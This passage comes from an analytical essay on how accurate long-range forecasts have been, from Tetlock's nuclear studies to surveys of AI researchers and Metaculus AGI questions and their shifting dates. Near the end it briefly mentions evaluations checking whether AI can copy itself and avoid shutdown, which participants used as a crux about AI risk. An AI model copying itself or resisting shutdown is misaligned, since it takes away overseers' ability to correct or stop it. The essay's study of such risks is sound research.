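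Research on how people judge risk would, if anything, predict the opposite error. Tetlock and colleagues describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how quickly a risk adds up over time. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 63% chance of happening within a century, but some people would still put the chance over the century at 1%. That mistake makes long-range probabilities too low, whereas PredictionBook's were too high. The kinds of events people asked about may have mattered more than how they reasoned about time.

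This pattern is a reason for caution about a 70% forecast that some dramatic event will happen within ten years. But it doesn't justify lowering every long-range AI forecast by the amounts in the table, because most of these questions weren't about AI, and forecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

### Questions that resolve early

A forecast can also end up in the wrong lead-time group if its question resolves "yes" before the deadline. Suppose someone gave a probability in 2020 that AI would reach a milestone by 2040, and AI reached it in 2025. An analyst who measures lead time up to the date the question resolved will count this as a five-year forecast instead of a 20-year one.

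Scoring long-range questions before they have all resolved can make a forecaster look much more accurate than the final scores will. Suppose 100 independent questions have a 20-year deadline, and each is about an event with a 5% chance of happening per year. A forecaster who knows this rate gives each event a 64% chance of happening by the deadline. After five years, about 23 of the events have happened, and the forecaster's Brier score on those questions is (1 − 0.64)² = 0.13, where lower is better. Once all 100 questions have resolved, the average score is 0.23.

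Rarer events have the opposite effect. If the yearly chance is 1%, the correct forecast is 18%. About five of the 100 events happen in the first five years, and the score on those is 0.67, far worse than the final average of 0.15. After five years, one forecaster appears skilled and the other incompetent, even though both gave the correct probabilities.

Early resolutions are unlikely to explain why people overestimated how likely distant events were. "Yes" results come in first, which should make forecasters look as if they had expected too few events. The overestimate on PredictionBook may therefore be larger than Dillon measured once the remaining questions resolve.

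When Grilo collected the Metaculus data in March 2023, only 2,337 of 5,335 questions had resolved, including 50 of the 199 about AI. The average time from publication to the resolution date was about 28 years for all questions and 30 for those about AI. The resolved AI questions are therefore mostly short-term ones, along with any longer ones that events settled early.

### Where the scored record stops

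The table shows how far ahead the main datasets reach.

| Dataset | Typical lead time | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | One month to a year | About 400 days in the published comparisons |
| Prieto's AI questions | Four months to two years | About two years |
| niplav's public Metaculus data | Median of about four months | 3.8 years |
| niplav's PredictionBook data | Median of just under four months | 10.2 years |
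| Tetlock's earlier expert forecasts | One to five years | Five years, apart from the small extra set |

On both websites, fewer than a quarter of the forecasts in niplav's data were made more than a year ahead. In Dillon's PredictionBook data, only 3% were made more than five years ahead. On that site, 76 users made 68% of the forecasts, and one of them made 9%, so even the longest record may reflect the habits of a small group.

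Metaculus' record was even shorter. According to Grilo, in March 2023 only eight questions had a crowd forecast from five years before resolution that could be scored. Metaculus started in 2015, so none of its forecasts could be scored at a lead time of ten years until 2025. For AI questions, the longest lead times on record are almost four years, in Hypermind's benchmark contest.

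## Long-range technology and AI forecasts whose dates have passed

Researchers have studied lead times beyond the ten years in niplav's data by grading much older predictions, mostly on subjects other than AI. They report hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from different rules for counting a hit, because nearly all of these studies graded sentences from old books and reports that gave no probabilities. The main exception is a small study by Tetlock.

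### Nuclear weapons and borders, up to 25 years ahead

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if the country had carried out at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he gave 34 people a similar list and also asked them about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The two rounds produced about 6,500 probabilities, and the last deadline passed in 2022.

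Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists and with two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change, and the other always uses the share of events that happened as its forecast probability, though nobody could have known that share in advance. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and lead time | Share that happened | Specialists | Generalists | No change | Hindsight rule |
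|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the generalists at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. In 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over generalists.

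Tetlock argues in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that the results undercut two common claims: that specialists can hardly beat generalists, and that accuracy falls the further ahead people look. The second part is hard to square with the table, where every group's score gets worse at each step. But some of the decline reflects harder questions, since more countries change in 25 years than in five. One way to allow for this is to work out how much of the hindsight rule's error the forecasters removed:

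skill = 1 − (forecasters' Brier score ÷ hindsight rule's Brier score)

The nuclear specialists removed about 67% of the error at ten years and 50% at 25 years. On borders, both groups removed about 36% at ten years and 12% at 25 years. These percentages are rough because the published scores have two decimal places, but the border forecasts had still lost most of their value by 25 years, unlike the nuclear forecasts.

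The nuclear result, however, depends on three events. India and Pakistan tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. The statistical test behind the specialists' advantage (p < 0.001) treated 126 combinations of country and lead time as separate observations, although the same countries appear repeatedly. But the specialists still led when Tetlock and colleagues treated only the three real cases as hard questions. They may well have known something the generalists didn't, but three events can't show how far such knowledge carries over to other subjects.

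The forecasters also worked under poor conditions. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought the risk was 3% had to round it to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Tetlock and colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

They also extended the trend in the scores to 100 years ahead and found that the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50%. Such a forecast is easy to beat when events are rare. On the 25-year nuclear questions, predicting "no change" scored 0.12, less than half the 0.25 that a constant 50% scores.

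In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The answers bear on whether a good record is a reason to trust someone's view of the distant future. For the first ten years, the specialists said 5% and the generalists 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened. For the next 100 years, the specialists said 40% and the generalists 42%, so knowing who had been more accurate would hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the long-range risk, as in the persuasion tournament. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73, which means a single event would have reversed the ranking.

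### Forecasts taken from books and reports

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one they found baffling. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 did. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

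Kahn and Wiener came closer than most futurists to stating how sure they were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90–95 per cent" of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thought this meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. His reason was a second, shorter list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That range covers probabilities from 17% to 83%, so anything on the main list should have had a probability above 83%.

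Suppose they gave each of the 100 innovations a probability of exactly 83%, and 45 arrived. Their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.17² + 0.55 × 0.83², or about 0.39, far worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to each. This is the clearest evidence of overconfidence in any of the old technology forecasts, although it depends on Muehlhauser's reading. The book also includes a disclaimer that it doesn't try to predict any particular aspect of the future.

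*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a much higher hit rate. Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Where the scores differed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing one, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew most about the field. The 81 statements averaged 0.76.

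Some of their choices made a high score easier to get. A technology counted if any advanced country had a working prototype that had passed its tests, or had it on sale or in experimental use, even if it was not widely adopted. The list also contains pairs of contradictory statements, and one statement in each pair was likely to be right whatever happened. One pair is about laser weapons. The first statement is that they will not be available on ground or air platforms, and the second is that a laser on a combat aircraft will be able to destroy other aircraft. The other pair has the same kind of contradiction about electromagnetic guns.

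Other choices worked against the forecasters. Kott and Perconti turned cautious statements, such as that a technology might be possible if research went well, into flat predictions that it would exist. They also finished grading in 2018, when a few technologies still had two years to appear. But they didn't count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, an omission they regard as a serious limitation.

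### Why the hit rates differ so much

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with an analysis by Fye and colleagues (2013), who found that only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead were successful, compared with 38–39% of those with shorter lead times. But the two studies scored forecasts differently. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the lead time. For a forecast made in 1975 about 1995, a lead time of 20 years, the event had to happen between 1989 and 2001. If it happened in 1985, the forecast failed, but Kott and Perconti's rule would have counted it as entirely right because the technology existed by the stated date.

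Many questions about AI ask for a date, so the stricter rule is more relevant to them, but it can also produce odd verdicts. Open Philanthropy paid the researchers behind the 2013 analysis to do a second one, at Bryce Space and Technology, using only long-range forecasts. They treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Muehlhauser found that this led to counterintuitive judgements in many cases, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

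Even a simple count of right and wrong forecasts needs a baseline for comparison. Kott and Perconti cite a study in which forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. That is decent evidence of some skill, but a simple rule such as always predicting "no change" might have done equally well.

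Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to check the nonfiction predictions of the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted reasonably thoughtful people who had predicted things a bit like advances in AI, and who weren't famous merely for having been right. Arb worked from 475 files containing about a third of the three men's nonfiction. It graded Asimov and Clarke as right somewhat less than half the time and Heinlein as right about a third of the time.

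Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, called the results not great but not terrible. That seems fair, but the percentages are weak evidence of skill because Arb had no contemporary poll to use as a baseline. Critics also disputed some of Arb's grades.

Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's used different methods but found similar subjects easier to forecast. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. In the military study, statements about sensing, communication and information processing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Albright suggested that people could extend existing trends in computing, since by 1967 its power had been rising and its cost falling steadily for years. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons for the difference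 were far from obvious.

The successful information technology forecasts were mostly about new uses for cheaper computers and better sensors. That success may not carry over to AI forecasts that depend on guessing how much computing power it would take to match human thought. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened later and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Forecasts of technology's effects had a worse record than forecasts of the technology itself. Technical expertise helped only slightly, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all.

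### Can these records show whether long-range forecasting works?

In a 2019 essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser argued that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. He knew of most of the studies above and thought they all had serious flaws. He cited the lack of baselines, the weak incentives for accuracy, the wording of the forecasts, the missing probabilities and the difficulty of finding the facts.

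Vague wording was the most basic problem. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Some forecasts were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, when the actual figure was about 370. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but a source the researchers found decades later counted only people aged 15 and over.

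The table compares the studies on the points that matter most for his argument.

| Study | Forecasts | Lead time | Who or what decided | Result | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues | About 6,500 answers to 82 questions, most at three lead times | 5, 10 and 25 years | Rules written in advance, with a few disputed cases | Brier scores of 0.05 to 0.15 at 25 years | Yes |
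| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average rating from eight judges | About 45% right | Only a general remark |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Marks from ten army scientists | Average mark of 0.76 | No |
| Mental health study | 18 | 30 years | Later assessment | 72% right | No |
| Leech | Several hundred | Mostly decades | Arb's own grading | A third to just under half right | Rarely |

Muehlhauser's argument holds up well for the four studies that graded prose forecasts. Kott and Perconti reported an accuracy of 73% if only marks above 0.5 counted as correct, 81% if marks of exactly 0.5 counted too, and 89% if it was enough that researchers still considered the technology promising. If graders can choose between 73% and 89% after the fact, a comparison with someone else's 45% means little. Without probabilities, nobody can measure the forecasts' calibration either.

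Tetlock's study came out four years after the essay and meets several of the objections. It has precise questions, stated probabilities and baselines, and its forecasters knew that someone planned to check their answers. It isn't the large and varied collection Muehlhauser asked for, because it covers only two subjects, which its designers picked for their slow pace. The results make it hard to maintain that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead. They don't show how common such successes are, which a forecaster would need to know to decide whether to trust a date for AGI.

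### Early predictions of human-level AI

AI forecasts have a long record of missing their dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gathered from books, papers and interviews. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

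Armstrong and Sotala found that the experts contradicted one another and that their dates looked much like those of non-experts and those in older predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction, made in more than a third of cases, was that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

If forecasters always say human-level AI is 20 years away, their forecasts don't contain much information. But the failures in the dataset are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was bound to be wrong, while a prediction for 2040 could not yet be judged. This is the reverse of the bias in tournament questions that can resolve "yes" early. The dataset might also list "1990" both for someone who gave AI a 20% chance of arriving by then and for someone who was certain it would, though the first forecast was reasonable.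 People with striking opinions were probably also more likely to be published.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began to collect researchers' forecasts more systematically in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported the first survey. The 352 respondents, about 21% of those invited, had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. They gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for 32 specific milestones, and some of the milestone dates have passed.

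| Milestone | Median year in the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Match the best players of the video game StarCraft II | About 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots could fold laundry in 2024, but more slowly than people |
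| Write simple algorithms in Python | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | DeepSeek reported a score above the best human's in 2025 |

Several of the researchers' dates were close for games, two or three years too late for writing and programming, and too early for laundry. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late, an error as striking as any in the prize contests. No official decided these outcomes, so the last column involves some judgement. For instance, the question required playing from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar didn't do.

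The Putnam result also shouldn't count when judging whether researchers were generally too cautious, because its median year is still far off and it is in the table only because AI reached the milestone early. Of the five milestones whose median year has arrived, three came early, one came late and StarCraft is debatable. Good medians would produce roughly this split, but five hand-picked milestones can't establish that the medians were good.

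The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has changed a lot. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of HLMI at 50%. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption.

| Survey | Combined 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
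| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The dates in these surveys haven't stayed a constant distance away, as those in Armstrong and Sotala's dataset did. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly moved, so the wait shrank about as fast as time passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the surveys of summer 2022 and autumn 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Only part of this change can be due to different people answering. The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that many of the forecasts for specific tasks had moved earlier too.

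The forecast dates also depend on how AI Impacts asks the question. It gives some respondents three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks for the year by which HLMI would be that likely. It gives the others three dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asks how likely HLMI is by each. Someone with consistent beliefs who names 2045 as the year for a 50% chance should also say 50% when asked about 2045. In practice, people asked for probabilities tend to give answers that imply later dates. One plausible reason is that being asked for a year leads people to picture HLMI arriving, while being asked for probabilities makes it easy to give a low number for every date.

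AI Impacts combines the two groups. It fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averages the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t. The headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. It therefore depends partly on how many people received each version of the question. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of two percentage points a year. At that rate, an average difference of ten points between the two versions would be worth about five years, as much as the whole change between the last two surveys. Comparing surveys is still fair if each uses the same mix of versions, but a single date such as 2042 has no special claim to be what researchers believe.

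Question wording matters even more. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap is more than three times the total change in the HLMI date since 2016.

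These surveys include probabilities, which most old forecasts lack, so they can eventually be scored. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't. They therefore gave the actual outcome a 90% chance, while someone who had said 1% would have given it 99%. That is a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which gives almost no reason to prefer either forecast.

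## Ways to test long-range AI forecasts before they resolve

To judge forecasts of when AGI will arrive before the 2040s, people have to check something other than the outcome, such as how a forecast changes over time or whether the developments it implies happen on schedule. Even these checks need a question that could eventually have a definite answer, and people don't agree on what AGI is.

### Three ways to decide that AGI has arrived

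Metaculus uses lists of tests. An early version of its best-known AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asked for a single system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, at the level of a prize called the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a word such as "it" refers to
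- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system also had to be "unified", able for example to explain its SAT answers, so that four separate programs joined together would not qualify. Developers could settle the question with a demonstration or a "confident credible statement". If people disputed the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice would vote on it.

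Metaculus now calls this "weakly general" AI and has a second question with stricter criteria. In Manifold's copy of that second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio.

The tests are precise, but a system could far exceed their requirements without anyone running them. AI companies have little reason to keep SAT papers out of their training data. A question may therefore stay unresolved only because nobody has tried the tests, as Dillon found with other Metaculus milestones.

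The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament relied on one person's judgement instead, by asking whether Nick Bostrom would have affirmed that AGI exists. Bostrom can consider everything he knows, including abilities that nobody thought to test in 2022. But forecasters then also have to predict his judgement, and he may be slow to commit himself or may change his mind about what AGI means. He was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so the question about that year also needs a replacement judge.

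LEAP's question about AGI combines a definition with a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. With a vote, the outcome doesn't depend on one person's judgment, but somebody may have to reassemble the panel decades after LEAP ends.

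The table shows what people forecast under each method.

| Question | Forecasters and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Crowd, October 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Crowd, October 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| LEAP vote | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| LEAP vote | Experts, spring 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
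| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | AI experts, 2022 | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so the last row is very rough.

The LEAP dates look earlier than they are, because they assume that the vote succeeds this century. The experts' middle half ran from 2039 to 2065. To find the date by which they thought AGI as likely as not, without that assumption, solve

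0.8 × F(t) = 0.5

where F(t) is the chance that the vote has succeeded by year t, given that it does so before 2100. F(t) must be 62.5%, halfway between the 50% they reached in 2050 and the 75% they reached in 2065. That gives a date of about 2057. It's approximate, since the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

### How much of the gap is due to definitions

The best way to measure how much a definition affects a forecast is to change the definition while keeping the forecasters the same. On Metaculus, the harder list of tests adds about three years to the forecast date. The effect was much larger in the 2022 tournament.

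Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave 13% to AGI by 2070, even though that allowed 20 more years. In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that had an equally profound effect. They gave 3.8% to "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning that world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that the survey offered no reward for accuracy. It was answered by 78 superforecasters, compared with about 30 for the Bostrom question, so some of the fall may be due to different people answering.

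The survey's forecasts contain a contradiction that can be found before 2070. The survey asked for the chance of more than 15% growth by 2070 and by 2100. The chance by 2100 should be at least as high, because the same event has 30 more years to happen.

| Group | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

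Anything that has happened by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so nobody's second number should be lower. If the same people answered both questions consistently, no group's median could fall. The number of respondents is the same for both questions in every row, so some people almost certainly contradicted themselves. People may have imagined a vivid story when they read "transformative AI" and thought of how rarely economies grow that fast when they read the question about growth. The AI experts' answer fell by two-thirds, so it's hard to treat 15% as a considered belief.

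A comparison within the tournament shows a similar gap. Superforecasters forecast future computing prices and spending. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses such forecasts to estimate when the computing power to train transformative AI will be affordable. With the superforecasters' numbers, it gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, nine times the 3.8% they gave when asked directly. But they could reject the 35% without contradicting their own forecasts, because the model also needs an estimate of how much computing power is enough, and that estimate was Cotra's.

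Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between groups. At the end of October 2022, the Metaculus median for its harder question was 2040. The tournament asked for the date of "advanced AI", defined by a similar list of criteria that also starts with a two-hour Turing test. Its experts forecast 2046 and its superforecasters 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120.

The disagreement is even wider now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives forecasts from members of the AI Futures Project for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. They put the chance of this before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. LEAP's definition is easier to meet in most respects, because a system needs to beat only a 90th-percentile professional, yet its experts gave about a 20% chance of a successful vote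 by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). A panel might take a few years to agree that AGI had arrived, and the November forecasts drew on six more months of news, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of more than a decade.

### How much a good forecast should move

As with LEAP's revisions, nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecast will move next. There is also a rule about how much a probability should move in total. Let p₀ be the first probability, p₁, p₂ and so on the later ones, and o the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The final probability is equal to the outcome, so all the changes along the way add up to o − p₀. If nobody can predict a change from earlier ones, the products of different changes average zero, which leaves

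E[(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …] = E[(o − p₀)²] = p₀(1 − p₀)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will pass some test this year. A trial version in June will either raise this to 50% or lower it to zero. For the current 20% to be right, good news must have a 40% chance, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The expected squared change in June is

0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06

After good news, the forecast must still move from 50% to either 0% or 100%, a squared change of 0.25. Good news comes 40% of the time, so this step adds 0.10 on average. The total is 0.16, or 0.2 × 0.8.

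The rule also works before the answer is known. Up to any date, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). In the example, p(1 − p) starts at 0.16 and averages 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 after June, so the expected squared movement is 0.06. If the squared movement across many questions is much larger than the fall in p(1 − p), forecasters are probably overreacting to news, and if it is much smaller, they are probably ignoring news.

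The rule applies to probabilities, so testing it on Metaculus requires converting the forecast dates into probabilities. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 19 April 2027, so the crowd gave a 50% chance of arrival by that median date. The last column gives an estimate of how that chance changed, based on a straight line drawn between the published quartiles.

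| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance by 19 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 | 50% |
| 20 June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 | March 2032 | About 32% |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | About 40% |

The squared movement is 0.18² + 0.08², or about 0.04, while p(1 − p) fell by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. The crowd therefore moved about 0.03 more than the rule predicts, but the rule describes an average, and a single question can easily differ from it by that much. The crowd also gained more than 100 forecasters over the period, and the median forecast doesn't have to follow the rule even if each person's forecasts do. A proper test would need dozens of unrelated AI questions, which are hard to find.

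### Why the date moves later when nothing happens

The median date for weakly general AI was April 2027 in August 2025, June 2028 in June 2026, and 23 August 2028 by late July 2026, so it moved 16 months later in 11 months. A median date is supposed to drift, so this movement isn't by itself a sign of poor forecasting, even though it looks like the predictable drift that a good forecaster should avoid.

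Suppose AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then about 6.6 years, no matter how much time has already passed. After five years without AGI, the median date has therefore moved five years later, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the yearly chance.

On average, the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed deadline doesn't change over time. For example, suppose the chance of AGI within ten years starts at 65%, with a 41% chance that it arrives in the first five. If it does, the forecast rises to 100%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 41%, the chance that it arrives in the remaining five years. The average is 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.65, which equals the starting forecast. Someone who looks only at questions that are still open will see only the forecasts that fell.

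The same reasoning shows how far the Metaculus date should have slipped. If F is the original distribution and AGI hasn't arrived by day s, the new median is the date t at which

F(t) = (1 + F(s))/2

In August 2025, the Metaculus crowd's quartiles implied about a 34% chance of arrival by 20 June 2026. Without an arrival, the passing of time alone should have moved the median to the point where the original distribution reached 67%, around spring 2029. The actual median that June was 23 June 2028, almost a year earlier. So although the median moved later, the crowd had apparently become more optimistic about AI.

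This assumes everyone agreed that weakly general AI hadn't arrived, but some forecasters may have disagreed. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile on Metaculus was 23 September, so the crowd put about a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some of these forecasts are probably out of date. Others may be deliberate, because the early rules date the arrival to the first public description of a system that the judges later accept, and some forecasters may believe such a system already exists.

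Previous changes in the forecasts are harder to explain by the passing of time, because they moved the predicted dates earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave the date as 2036. It had fallen to 2028 by the end of October 2022 and to January 2026 by July 2023. On the harder question, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a move from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. Repeated large moves in one direction suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly, but a few real surprises, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, could also have caused them. The later moves in the opposite direction make a constant bias less likely.

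The AI Futures Project has also moved its own dates both later and earlier. In December 2025 it moved them later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and reports his new date of around 2030. In April, he brought forward his median for AI that replaces all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

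The blogger thezvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who revised their dates in November should have done so months earlier. This complaint is an informal version of the movement test. It seems fair for anyone who had ignored AI companies' reports of their own progress, but less fair for the AI Futures Project, which had been publishing revisions all year.

### Looking for questions that would settle it by 2030

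If two camps disagree about 2100 because they expect different things in 2030, they can test their views by waiting a few years. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together, to look for near-term questions that underlie such disagreements. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group were domain experts, mostly suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists.

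Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and learned to summarise the other side's arguments well. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

| Group | Start | End |
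|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change wasn't all due to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

The participants then searched for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while a "no" would reassure the worried group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Learning the answer should reduce the median pair of opponents' disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

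The institute's examples of useful questions help explain why that effect was disappointingly small. In one, a worried person starts with an estimate of 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. In another, a sceptic starts at 1% and considers a question that also has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise that estimate to 3.37%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%.

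Now suppose these were the same question. The expected gap after the answer is

0.2 × (6.2 − 3.37) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 0.41) = 24 percentage points

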